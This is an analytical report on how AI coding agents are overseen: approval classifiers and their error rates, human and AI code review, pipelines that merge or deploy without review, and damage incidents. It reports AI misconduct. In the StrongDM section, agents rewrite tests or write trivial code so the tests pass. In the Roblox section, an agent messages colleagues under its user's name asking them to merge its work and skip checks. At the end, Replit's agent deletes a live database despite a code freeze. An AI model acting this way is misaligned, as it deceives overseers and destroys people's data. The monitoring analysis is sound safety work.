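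In auto mode, a *classifier*, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, replaces the user's approval. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no check. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

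The default rules block pushing changes straight to a project's main code and running production deployments, but the classifier's decision also depends on what the user has authorized. A developer who asks the agent to fix the invoice date has authorized a patch on a separate branch but not a release, so the classifier should stop the agent if it attempts one.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, though Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. The auto-approval rate is now a much less useful measure of trust, because even a new user's first session on those three plans runs without prompts by default. The earlier figure of 40% for experienced users counted sessions in which someone had chosen to run without prompts.

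OpenAI and the coding-tool company Cursor have made similar changes and now review some agent actions automatically. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would previously have required a person's approval. The automatic reviewer denied seven, and only three ended with a question to the user. At Cursor, automatic review is the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

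### How often the classifiers are wrong

A classifier can block a harmless action or let a dangerous one through. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rates for both errors, measured on very different material.

| System | Tested on | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
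| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests from OpenAI staff's sessions | Blocked 0.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial attacks using hidden instructions, three types | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% miss rate matters most because it comes from actions Claude had actually attempted at Anthropic. It is also the least precise figure, since it represents about nine misses out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

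Whether 17% is acceptable depends on how many such actions a person would have caught. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

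The testers were working in someone else's test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose commands could affect the company's customer database might read more carefully. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, and a comparison of flagged sessions cannot show how often harm occurs in all sessions. Outside firms have attacked auto mode at Anthropic's request, and most of their attacks failed.

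The evidence supports replacing a tired person with a classifier for routine commands, but not replacing a careful person where a mistake would be serious. Anthropic does not claim otherwise, and still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it is making high-stakes changes to production systems.

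## Company pipelines in which a person approves each merge

A classifier can approve an agent's commands, but at many companies a person still decides whether to merge each pull request, even when nobody watched the agent work. GitHub's Copilot coding agent works this way. Its default settings matter a good deal because developers tend to leave defaults alone, as Cihon and colleagues found with AutoGen.

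### GitHub's agent, from issue to review

When GitHub launched the agent in 2025, a developer started it by assigning it an issue. The agent started a temporary virtual machine, copied the project onto it and searched the code for relevant parts. It could also read images, so a screenshot of the misdated invoice would have helped. It then opened a *draft pull request* (marked as unfinished) and added its changes there as it worked, while a log showed its reasoning and test runs. When it finished, it tagged the developer for review. If she left a comment, for example that the date would be wrong in July, the agent revised the patch.

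GitHub recommended the agent for tasks of low to medium complexity in well-tested code. The invoice fault is simple enough, but the billing software is not well tested for this purpose if all its date tests use January.

GitHub set four restrictions by default. The agent could write only to branches it had created and reach only internet addresses on an approved list. The developer who requested a pull request could not approve it. Continuous integration did not run until a person allowed it.

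That last restriction matters because running the tests means running the agent's code on a machine that may hold passwords and other secrets. If hidden instructions in an issue have misled the agent, its code could do damage during the test run, before any reviewer can refuse the patch.

GitHub also applied each project's *branch protection*, the rules a project sets for its main code, such as how many people must approve a change before it can merge. The ban on approving one's own request has an effect only where these rules require an approval.

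GitHub has since loosened several of these arrangements and tightened one.

| | At launch in 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests of the agent's changes | Wait for a person | Administrators can remove the wait |
| Where the agent can write | Only branches it created | Also a developer's own branch, when she asks for a fix |
| Reviewers' comments | The agent picks them up automatically | It acts only when someone with write access addresses it |
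| Obstacles to a merge | Left to the developer | Copilot can watch for them and fix them |
| Approval | Not by the person who made the request | Copilot's code review can also approve |

GitHub made it possible to skip human approval of the Copilot coding agent's Actions workflows because waiting for a person delays the agent's feedback from tests, according to *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Approval is still required by default. By June 2026, a developer whose tests had failed could press a button to have the agent push a fix to the developer's own branch, according to GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* (2026). An earlier change limited which pull request comments the agent treats as commands, because developers wanted to leave notes without the agent acting on them, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding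 agent* (2025).

GitHub now offers Agent Merge, which fixes failed checks and conflicts that block a pull request. Copilot's code review can now also approve a pull request, though the approval is only advisory unless the project's rules count it. If they do, one Copilot product could write a patch and another could approve it, and a person might only press the merge button.

GitHub has also added automatic scans for insecure code, vulnerable components and leaked passwords, which run before the agent finishes its pull request (Bhati, 2026, *Beyond Code Generation*). In 2026 GitHub extended the scans to agents from other companies, and it says they had already stopped hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities.

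### Agents built in-house at Stripe, Ramp and Spotify

Stripe, a payments company, has hundreds of millions of lines of code, much of it using in-house libraries that are not in models' training data. It built its own agents, called minions, to work with the tools its engineers already had. According to Stripe's *Minions*, an engineer usually starts one by tagging it in a Slack discussion, and the minion receives the whole thread and any linked pages. When Stripe's systems detect a test that passes and fails unpredictably, they open a ticket with a button that a person must press to start a minion.

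When a minion, Stripe's coding agent, works on a task, a model writes the change. Ordinary code then runs the style checks and pushes the branch, so the model can't skip either step. The first checks take less than five seconds. CI then runs a selection from more than three million tests. Some failures come with an automatic fix, and the minion gets one attempt to fix the rest. After the second CI run, the branch goes back to the engineer because Stripe thinks further rounds aren't worth running.

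The engineer who started the run then reads the patch and can ask for changes or edit it herself. If she is satisfied, she opens the pull request and asks another engineer to review it. Stripe says in the second part of *Minions* that it merges over 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code, up from 1,000 when the first part appeared. InfoQ (2026) reported the higher figure in March.

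Stripe restricts minions mainly by limiting their access. Minions run on machines that cannot reach customer data, live services or the open internet, so they need no approval prompts. Stripe has not named any kind of code that minions are barred from changing, although the software handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year. A faulty patch could do serious damage, but two engineers would have to accept it first.

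Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, puts more effort into letting its agent, Inspect, check its own work. Ramp's *Why We Built Our Own Background Agent* says that Inspect can run tests, read performance data from Ramp's systems and look up which features are switched on. When it changes a web page, it checks the result visually and sends the user screenshots and a live preview. These would be a useful check on the invoice, since anyone can see whether it says 3 March. Ramp wants Inspect to be limited "only by model intelligence itself", which leaves little room for a list of forbidden tasks.

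Many of Inspect's users are not programmers. Modal, which supplies the sandboxes, says in *Running background agents in production* that Ramp built Inspect for product managers and designers as well as engineers. One of Inspect's creators told Linear, a maker of planning software, that a designer can do most of the work on a change and then hand the session to an engineer. The engineer then reviews code that no programmer asked for or wrote, so she may be the first person to consider how it fits the rest of the system.

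Spotify added its agent, Honk, for more complex code changes. Its existing system, Fleet Management, already worked well for simple ones. Fleet Management makes one change across hundreds or thousands of software components, for example to update a shared library. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, most of which merged with no person involved.

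Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that the company's agent, Honk, had produced over 1,500 merged pull requests by November 2025. By the following March, the rate was 1,000 every ten days, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026). A later part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a team that used Honk to move thousands of users of old datasets to new versions and estimated that it had saved ten weeks of engineering work. Spotify has too many components for anyone to supervise each run, so *Background Coding Agents* (2025) concentrates on the automatic feedback an agent needs to get its changes right.

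### Why the merge stays with a person

If the billing company sends a month of misdated invoices, its customers will want to know who approved the change. An agent can produce an explanation, but it can't be dismissed, sued or bound by a contract. This problem arose in 2018 with Repairnator's patch for Eclipse Ditto.

Each contributor to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. As of early 2026, the kernel's guidance on AI assistants forbids agents to add that line. A person must review all the AI-generated code, sign for it and take full responsibility, and can credit the agent in a separate "Assisted-by" line. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read AI-written code themselves before they ask anyone else to review it. It also bars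 agents from acting in the project's online spaces without a person's approval.

Both projects already had human maintainers deciding on merges. Their rules add a second person, who must read the code before submitting it, so that maintainers don't spend time on code from a stranger's agent that nobody has read. Similarly, Stripe's engineers read a minion's work before opening the pull request.

PCI DSS, the security standard that auditors apply to businesses that handle payment cards, requires documented approval by an authorized party for changes to running systems, and a procedure for returning to a secure state if a change fails. If a company reviews code manually, someone other than the author must do it. The standard also allows automated review, so a person does not have to read every line.

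As with the review counts on GitHub, it matters who counts as the author. If the agent does, the developer who requested the patch could approve it alone. GitHub's launch rules and Stripe's procedure both prohibit this, which seems right, since the requester may have passed on to the agent a misunderstanding that a reviewer needs to catch.

Anthropic sells an automatic code reviewer but advises teams that adopt it to keep a human reviewer too, by setting up branch protection that requires approval from a *code owner*, the person or group responsible for the files being changed.

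### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of human approval argue that agents will produce so many patches that reviewers will approve each one after ten seconds, and that an audit record will not show how brief the reviews were.

Suppose the billing company's ten developers each spend three hours a week on review. With 60 patches a week, each patch gets half an hour. If agents raise the number to 300, each gets six minutes. To keep spending half an hour on each patch, every developer would have to review for 15 hours a week, more than a third of a normal working week. The company might hire more reviewers or merge fewer patches, but either would reduce the savings it wanted from the agents.

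Some evidence suggests that people review code less carefully as output grows. At the company studied by He and colleagues, output per developer doubled while written review comments became much rarer. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer tripled in a year, that review became a bottleneck, and that developers skim many pull requests. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) cites a Harvard study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms as support for the same concern.

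Anthropic responded by having several agents review nearly every pull request. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Some of those comments presumably point out faults that people had missed, but Anthropic sells the reviewer and also decides what counts as substantive. Bhati raises the more basic problem that when one model writes a change and another approves it, it is unclear what independent evidence remains that the change is sound. But requiring a person to read every line would limit agents to human reading speed. Bhati would match the review to the risk, giving documentation a light check and requiring independent tests, security scans and a staged release for dangerous changes. This is sensible, but it depends on someone sorting the changes correctly.

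People can fall far behind in reading the code that agents write, as the Claude Code team at Anthropic shows. Claude writes roughly 90% of the product's code, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and few people would read all of them before approving the result. Nobody at Stripe could have held hundreds of millions of lines in mind before agents arrived either, but an engineer who wrote part of a system knew that part and might remember that it already had a time-zone function.

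The reviewer's workload also depends on who starts the work. At Stripe a person starts each run, so the number of patches depends on how many the engineers want. Anthropic's Claude Tag works inside a team's chat channels. Anthropic's Cat Wu said in an interview with Willison that a user can tell it once to watch a channel and open a pull request for every bug report. After that, the reviewer's workload depends on how many bugs people report.

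A quick approval still has some value. The reviewer may notice that a patch touches the customer database and read it carefully, and if something breaks, the company knows whom to ask. But a developer who approves 50 patches a week without time to read them takes the blame for faults she had little chance of preventing. If the company wants her approval to protect its customers, it has to limit how many patches she receives.

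### What the published shares leave out

Companies often publish how much of their code agents write. These figures measure different things, and none includes everything a reader needs to judge how much the agents did alone.

| Company | Published figure | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Over 1,300 a week | Merged pull requests with no human-written code | Failed runs, and the company's total |
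| Spotify | 1,000 every ten days | Merged pull requests from Honk | How many repeat the same change |
| Ramp | 3 in 4 | Merged pull requests | Size, and edits by engineers |
| Anthropic | 65% | Pull requests in product engineering | Size, and edits by engineers |
| Anthropic's Claude Code team | About 90% | Code in the product | Difficulty, and wordiness |

Ramp's figure comes from Port's *Inside Ramp's software factory*, a compilation by a software vendor, and Anthropic's 65% from the interview with Wu.

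In a hypothetical month, the billing company merges 100 pull requests, 65 of them written by the agent. If the agent's patches change 20 lines each and people's change 200, the agent wrote only 16% of the changed lines. If it attempted 130 jobs to produce those 65 patches, and developers had to rework 20 of the patches, it finished 45 of 130 jobs without help, or 35%. The company could truthfully announce 65%, and nobody outside it could work out the other two percentages.

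Difficulty is harder to measure. A hundred pull requests that each rename the same function in a different component may take less thought than one that corrects an invoice date. An engineer who gives the agent the routine work and keeps the hard work may spend most of her week on the few pull requests counted as hers.

Stripe's count is stricter than most because it leaves out any pull request to which a person added code. If an engineer finishes a minion's partly correct patch by hand, the pull request isn't included in the 1,300. But if she gives the minion further instructions and it writes all the code in the second version, the pull request counts as entirely the minion's work, even though she found the fault.

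### METR's visit to Anthropic

Anthropic has published a larger figure than any of these, reporting that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of that code under the engineer's direction and review. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that researchers' total output would still have more than doubled if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. The assumption that the new code is no wordier is also doubtful when a model writes it.

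METR staff later worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including records of AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training with full autonomy, though researchers described "signs of life". People were therefore still essential to the most important work, even though Claude writes most of the company's code. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible. That is much less than the eightfold increase in the code count. The two figures cover different periods and use different units, but the gap suggests that merged code is a poor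 measure of results.

The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives no separate figures for the stages of model training, so readers can't tell how much of the code for those stages a person had read before it merged. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information. According to the report, it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding details that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

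## Company pipelines that merge or deploy without human review

At Stripe, two engineers read each patch by a minion, the company's coding agent, before it merges. A few teams have dropped human review and let agents merge their own work. Roblox, the games platform, lets some changes reach users before anyone has read the code. The people who built these pipelines also wrote the main accounts of them, usually within a few months of starting.

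### Merging without a required reviewer

In August 2025, a team at OpenAI started an internal product from an empty repository and decided that people would write none of its code. OpenAI's *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that after five months the product had about a million lines of code, all written by Codex, and some 1,500 merged pull requests. The number of engineers directing the work grew from three to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI staff have used the product.

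People choose the work, turn users' feedback into conditions that a change must meet, and check the results. An engineer describes a task in a prompt, and Codex writes the patch, reviews it, asks other agents for reviews and revises it until all the reviewing agents approve. Human review of the pull request is optional, and Codex often merges it. The team also made it possible to run a separate copy of the product for each change, so that Codex can click through it, read its logs and record one video of the bug and one of the repair. In the invoice example, the first video would show 4 March and the second 3 March.

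Few checks can block a merge. When a test fails unpredictably, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, so corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work, but concedes that this approach would be irresponsible for a team that produces fewer changes. The argument also depends on somebody noticing the mistake and a later patch undoing the harm. That is plausible for a tool whose users mostly work at the company that builds it, but much less so for billing software, where fixing the program doesn't correct the invoices already sent.

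The code also deteriorated in a way that no single review would have caught, because Codex copies the patterns it finds, including poor ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday clearing up "AI slop". They then wrote their preferences down as rules, and Codex now scans for violations on a schedule and opens small clean-up requests, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo does not know whether the design will stay coherent over several years, and gives no rate of faults, reverts or outages. These omissions matter because OpenAI sells Codex. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, doubts that a harness can fully replace developers' experience and suggests using one to direct their attention to where it matters most.

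*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) describes KubeStellar Console, an open-source project that also lets agents merge. It is a dashboard for people who run software on many clusters of machines. Anderson, who works at IBM Research, began building it with coding agents in December 2025 and drew a six-level model from the experience. At Level 5, agents propose changes and a person approves each merge. At Level 6, the agents merge the changes themselves, while people set the policy and check afterwards. The project reached Level 6 in April 2026 with Hive, a system Anderson built to run several agents at once.

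Hive works on issues that users open and on problems that scheduled scans find, such as failing tests and outdated components. Each agent claims a job in a shared ledger so that no two repair the same fault. A pull request that passes its checks merges without human review, unless it changes code that the maintainer has marked as high-risk. The system drops an issue after three failed attempts and notifies the maintainer. A separate hourly check opens issues for errors in the running product.

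The agents also help decide whether a complaint describes a fault. One user reported that the dashboard showed a cluster as "healthy" while programs on it could not start. Within ten minutes the system replied that the label covers only the machines, not the programs. That was correct by the project's definition, though a human maintainer might have found the label confusing and changed it.

Anderson considers testing the most important investment in the project and takes unreliable tests more seriously than OpenAI's team does. One test of dragging items across the screen passed only 85% of the time, and Anderson spent three days repairing it because its result helped decide what could merge. With ten such tests failing independently, a sound patch would pass them all only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time. Rerunning failed tests lets more sound patches through, but also more faulty ones. A patch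 with a fault that appears in half of all runs has a 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88% chance of passing at least one of three runs.

In its first week, Hive merged at least 20 pull requests on its own, with a median repair time of about 20 minutes and no production incidents. If it merged close to 20, the true rate of incidents per merge could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Anderson credits Hive with doubling the project's merges in April, to 81 a day, but Hive had been running for only about one of the nearly four weeks counted. Anderson acknowledges that a week is too short to judge long-term behaviour and that a dashboard is not safety-critical.

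### From a prompt to Roblox's homepage

Neither OpenAI's team nor Anderson explains who decides when merged code reaches users. Roblox's project set out to automate that step too, going from a written request to a change in the running service "with no human intervention". Swerdlow, the senior director in charge of the project, presented it at an engineering conference in *Prompt to Prod*.

The company started with experiments on its homepage, because an experiment can be limited to a small group of users. Setting one up required a person to step in at 18 points, often in an internal tool that no agent could operate. Engineers spent four weeks connecting those tools. They then found gaps in the ordinary protections: there were too few tests, some changes skipped the trial environment, and nothing rolled these changes back automatically. Swerdlow says most of the hard work was on this infrastructure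 and had little to do with AI.

Roblox also had to change its own rules. It had required a person to review every code change, and its policy and compliance staff at first refused to accept an AI reviewer instead. Partly to persuade them, the company collected data comparing human and AI reviewers, and then dropped the requirement for these changes. It also lifted a ban on deployments at certain hours. Agents can now write, review, approve and deploy these changes, and revert them if something goes wrong.

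This applies to what Swerdlow calls "a small subset" of production changes, mainly on the homepage, though Roblox has been automating eight or nine other kinds of work. Roblox has also tried having a model judge which pull requests are too minor to bring down the service, so that those can merge automatically. Swerdlow says these judgments are pretty good but "not always right". According to *Prompt to Prod*, the QCon AI page for the talk, people remain accountable for what ships.

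Roblox reports that the median number of new features per engineer, counted by using a model to classify pull requests, rose by 22% in about six months. The figure covers the company's engineers in general, so it is weak evidence about the changes that nobody reviewed. Most agent use at Roblox is still closely supervised. The median turn lasts 40 seconds, about the same as at Anthropic, and only one in a thousand exceeds 2.1 hours. An audience member asked whether shipping without review had ever caused trouble or lost data. Swerdlow described the safeguards a company needs but did not say whether any failure had occurred.

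### Tests that the agent cannot see

StrongDM sells software that controls which of a company's systems each employee can use. Its AI team, founded by three people in July 2025, does not allow people to write or review code, which is the strictest policy of any of these projects. People still define what the software should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter.

McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains why ordinary tests were not enough. An agent that has to make a narrow test pass may write a program that returns "true" whatever the input. If the test is stored with the code, the agent can rewrite the test instead. The team therefore describes complete user tasks, which it calls *scenarios*, and often keeps them outside the codebase. Agents run the software through each scenario repeatedly, and a model judges whether the result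 would satisfy the user. The overall score is

satisfaction = satisfactory runs / all runs.

An average like this can hide a serious fault. Suppose the billing company runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and one of them is a sale at half past midnight in July. The five-hour patch fails all 20 runs of that scenario and passes the other 980, so its satisfaction is 98%. The company would see the problem only if it also checked each scenario's score.

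Hidden tests cannot catch a requirement that their writers overlooked, so if nobody wrote a scenario for July, the patch scores 100%. They also miss faults that ordinary use does not reveal. An agent might leave a way for one shop to read another's invoices, and every scenario would still pass. The tests also become less secret over time, because whenever agents revise the software after it fails a scenario, they learn a little about what that scenario tests. After many rounds, the software may work better in the scenarios than for other users.

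StrongDM's software depends on outside services that would block or charge for thousands of test runs an hour, so the team built working imitations of six of them, including the login service Okta and the chat service Slack. Willison, who visited in October 2025, understood that agents had built each imitation from the service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, added that each had to work with the popular software libraries developers use to connect to the real service. The imitations also let the team simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

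Tests against these imitations miss any fault that depends on how they differ from the real services. Suppose the billing software sends its invoices to an outside accounting service that converts every date to universal time, and the documentation omits this. The imitation stores 3 March, the scenario passes, and the customer's real accounts show 4 March. Thousands more runs would not reveal the fault, because the imitation makes the same mistake every time. To catch it, the team would have to compare the imitation regularly with the live service.

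When Willison visited the team three months after it was founded, it had working demonstrations of its agent, its imitations and a crowd of simulated users. McCarthy does not report how many faults reached customers, who deploys the software or how the team undoes a bad release. The account is therefore better evidence that a team can build software this way than that the software is sound. McCarthy also tells teams to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month and considers a serious drawback.

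Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) finds it striking that StrongDM, a security company, regards human review as an obstacle, and argues that existing regulation is not ready for this approach. A regulator investigating why StrongDM released a faulty program could examine the test scenarios and their scores, but would have no human reviewer to question about the code.

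### Agents as reviewers

OpenAI and Roblox use agents to review patches before they are merged. Roblox's agent follows rules extracted from three years of comments on about 700,000 pull requests. Software grouped similar comments and turned each group into a rule. Teams then chose which rules to adopt, and were most likely to adopt a rule when they could see that one of the company's best engineers had made the original comment.

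Developers at Roblox now accept nearly 70% of the AI reviewer's suggestions, compared with 55% of those from people, and Swerdlow concludes that the AI reviews are better. But the acceptance rate doesn't count missed faults, so a reviewer that finds only one of ten faults in a patch can still score 100%. People may also suggest more demanding changes, such as a different design, which developers are more likely to decline. Roblox could compare AI and human reviewers more fairly by planting known faults in patches and counting how many each finds.

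Agent reviewers are most likely to miss a misunderstanding that they share with the author. If the issue asks for "the local date" and both models take that to mean the customer's time zone instead of the shop's, the reviewer will find nothing wrong. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of faults. All three would miss a given fault 0.8% of the time (0.2³) if their mistakes were independent, and 20% of the time if they always missed the same faults. The true figure for a given team lies between these, and neither company has published one. Using different models, or showing the reviewer the issue and the patch but not the author's explanation, would probably lower the figure.

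An agent may also try to influence its reviewers. Swerdlow describes a friend at an AI company who left an agent working on a task overnight. The agent messaged the friend's colleagues under the friend's name, asking them to merge its pull request and skip the checks. Roblox now gives agents their own identity in its audit records, so anyone investigating can tell such a message from one sent by a person.

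### Small releases and automatic rollback

A team that can't be sure a patch is sound can release it to a few users or machines first, as AWS does with its "one box". Engineers call this a *canary release*. Software can then compare the new version's errors and delays with those of the old one. Roblox (2025) says this comparison stopped hundreds of bugs from reaching its full service in the first six months, but does not say how many got past it.

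A canary release can detect a fault only if somebody triggers it. If a fault affects a share p of requests and the new version handles n of them, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 requests. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests, and even then a single error may not stand out among those that any large service produces. A canary release therefore works well for common, obvious failures but poorly for rare ones. Like AWS's alarms, it also misses faults that never register as errors, such as the July invoices. For example, a change to Roblox's homepage could recommend games that are wrong for a child's age without causing more errors.

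*Automatic rollback* misses the same problems, because it depends on the same measurements. It also restores the program but not the data. If the new version has deleted records, or stored them in a form that the old version can't read, rolling back may leave the service broken.

Rapid merging makes rollback harder still. At KubeStellar's April rate of 81 merges a day, a fault found after a week has more than 560 later changes on top of it, some of which may depend on it. Restoring last week's version would also remove those changes, so the team would probably have to write a fix instead. Anderson's requirements for Level 6 include a written and rehearsed rollback procedure. Rehearsing with a week-old fault would be more informative than undoing the latest merge.

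### Agents that look after running systems

AWS sells an agent, AWS DevOps Agent, for finding out why a service failed and deciding what to do about it. In KubeFM's *AI-Powered Incident Response on Kubernetes*, Greg Eppel of AWS explains that the agent maps how the parts of a customer's system depend on one another, compares signals from across the system, and traces the failure to a likely cause, which may be in the code. It also looks for problems that recur across incidents. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that such agents help small teams find causes and patch faster.

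An agent can look for a cause alone at little risk because the work is mostly reading. Whether it may also repair the system depends heavily on the customer. Sato's (2026) Japanese setup guide, *AWS DevOps Agentの全体構造と設定箇所を図解してみた*, shows that administrators use three separate roles to choose which services the agent connects to, which resources it may investigate and which permissions it holds. The same product could therefore be limited to diagnosing problems at one company and have much wider powers at another. Microsoft Azure has a similar product called SRE Agent.

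*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 1 December 2026) reported a further step towards autonomy at AWS. How big a step it is for a customer depends on what its agents may control. Restarting a server or rolling back a release is usually reversible, so a company might reasonably let an agent do either alone. A person should approve data deletion, because it usually can't be undone. Raising an alarm threshold belongs to control-plane authority, even though it looks harmless, because it can stop people from hearing about the next failure.

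Fixed rules can handle some automatic repairs without an agent. AWS's pipeline was already rolling back bad releases this way in 2020. Engineers can read a rule in advance and test it on past outages, which is harder with an agent that might choose a different remedy each time. An agent is more useful for failures that no rule covers, but its mistakes are also hardest to predict in those cases.

### DeepSeek's agent that finds its own work

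Most of the agents described so far wait for an issue, a prompt, an alert or a schedule. On 31 October 2026, a team at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the design of Super-Agent, which reads a software team's group chat and GitHub project and can identify problems to fix without being asked. Li Shuiqing (2026), in *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*, reports that a version used inside DeepSeek has noticed bugs in a group chat where nobody had mentioned the agent, and opened pull requests to fix them.

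Such an agent could start work without being asked if a developer at the billing company wrote "odd, the Toronto invoice has tomorrow's date". A simple program first discards messages from irrelevant sources, and a model then checks whether any of the rest need action. One agent assigns the jobs, and others carry them out separately. The design also lets the system try a repair in the background before anyone confirms they want one. In tests on artificial workloads, it finished half of its tasks within 12.4 minutes and 95% within 15.7 minutes. The tests did not measure how often it was right to start a task.

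The public version of Super-Agent is much more restrained by default. It acts only on explicit requests from approved people and on rules that the team has written (Pogorelec, 2026, *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work*). It records which other messages it would have acted on, but does nothing about them. DeepSeek advises teams to read those records before they let the agent act on such messages. This is a sensible way to measure an agent's judgment, because the team can count how many of the proposed jobs its members would have wanted done.

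By default, people also do the merging. The software around the model enforces the list of who may request work, but it has no merge rules. Whether the agent turns on automatic merging depends on an instruction in its prompt, which a team can edit and a model might misread. A project that wants to be sure a person reviews code before it merges would still need branch protection on GitHub. Constantin (2026) notes in *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats* that DeepSeek calls the release a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product", and that the public code differs from the internal version.

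### Who decides at each step

The table leaves out AWS DevOps Agent, because its powers vary from customer to customer.

| Pipeline | Chooses the work | Judges the patch | Merges | Deploys | Undoes a bad release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal product | Person, with clean-up by fixed schedule | Agents; a person may | Often an agent | Not reported | Not reported |
| StrongDM | Person | Agents, using hidden scenarios | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
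| Roblox, homepage experiments | Person | Agent | Agent | Agent, through fixed stages | Fixed rule or agent |
| KubeStellar Console | Users and scheduled scans | Tests and agents | Fixed rule; a person for high-risk code | Not reported | Agent, by the definition of Level 6 |
| DeepSeek's Super-Agent, default settings | Person, or a rule the team wrote | Person | Person | Not reported | Not reported |

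Of these accounts, only Roblox's clearly describes agents taking a change all the way to users, and only for a small part of its work. Only Anderson reports how many unreviewed merges caused an incident, and that count covers one week. The people reporting also have reasons to be optimistic. OpenAI sells its agent, StrongDM promotes its methods and tools, and Swerdlow and Anderson are describing projects they lead.

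In a May 2026 survey, Barnes and colleagues found that people kept control of merging and of the pipeline's own rules. The finding about merging no longer describes the whole field. OpenAI's team and KubeStellar Console's maintainer had already given up control of merging before the survey appeared, and Roblox has since described doing the same. However, these are two companies' internal pipelines and one maintainer's own project, while the survey examined prototypes and products. DeepSeek's public prototype still leaves merging to people unless a team changes the instruction.

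The finding about the pipeline's rules has held up better. At Roblox, people decided to drop the review requirement and the restriction on deployment hours. KubeStellar's system adjusts one of its own rules by blocking any category of work in which fewer than 20% of the agents' pull requests are merged. It blocked one category after 11 of 140 attempts were merged. But Anderson set the 20% threshold, and blocking a category only narrows what the agents may do.

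OpenAI's project is the most likely exception. Codex writes the project's continuous-integration settings and release tools as well as the product, and it often merges its own pull requests. Lopopolo describes no separate approval for the files that contain the rules. If there is none, an agent could loosen a check that later patches must pass and merge that change before anyone sees it. Lopopolo does not report that this has happened. OpenAI could find out by counting the merged pull requests that changed those files without a person's approval.

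## Incidents in which coding agents damaged running systems

Neither OpenAI's team nor Roblox reports whether an unreviewed change has ever damaged its running product. Most public information about such failures comes from people who lost data, employees who spoke to reporters, and companies responding to those accounts.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where people build programs by describing them to an agent. He had spent nine days using it to build a web page for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then told the agent to freeze the code. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

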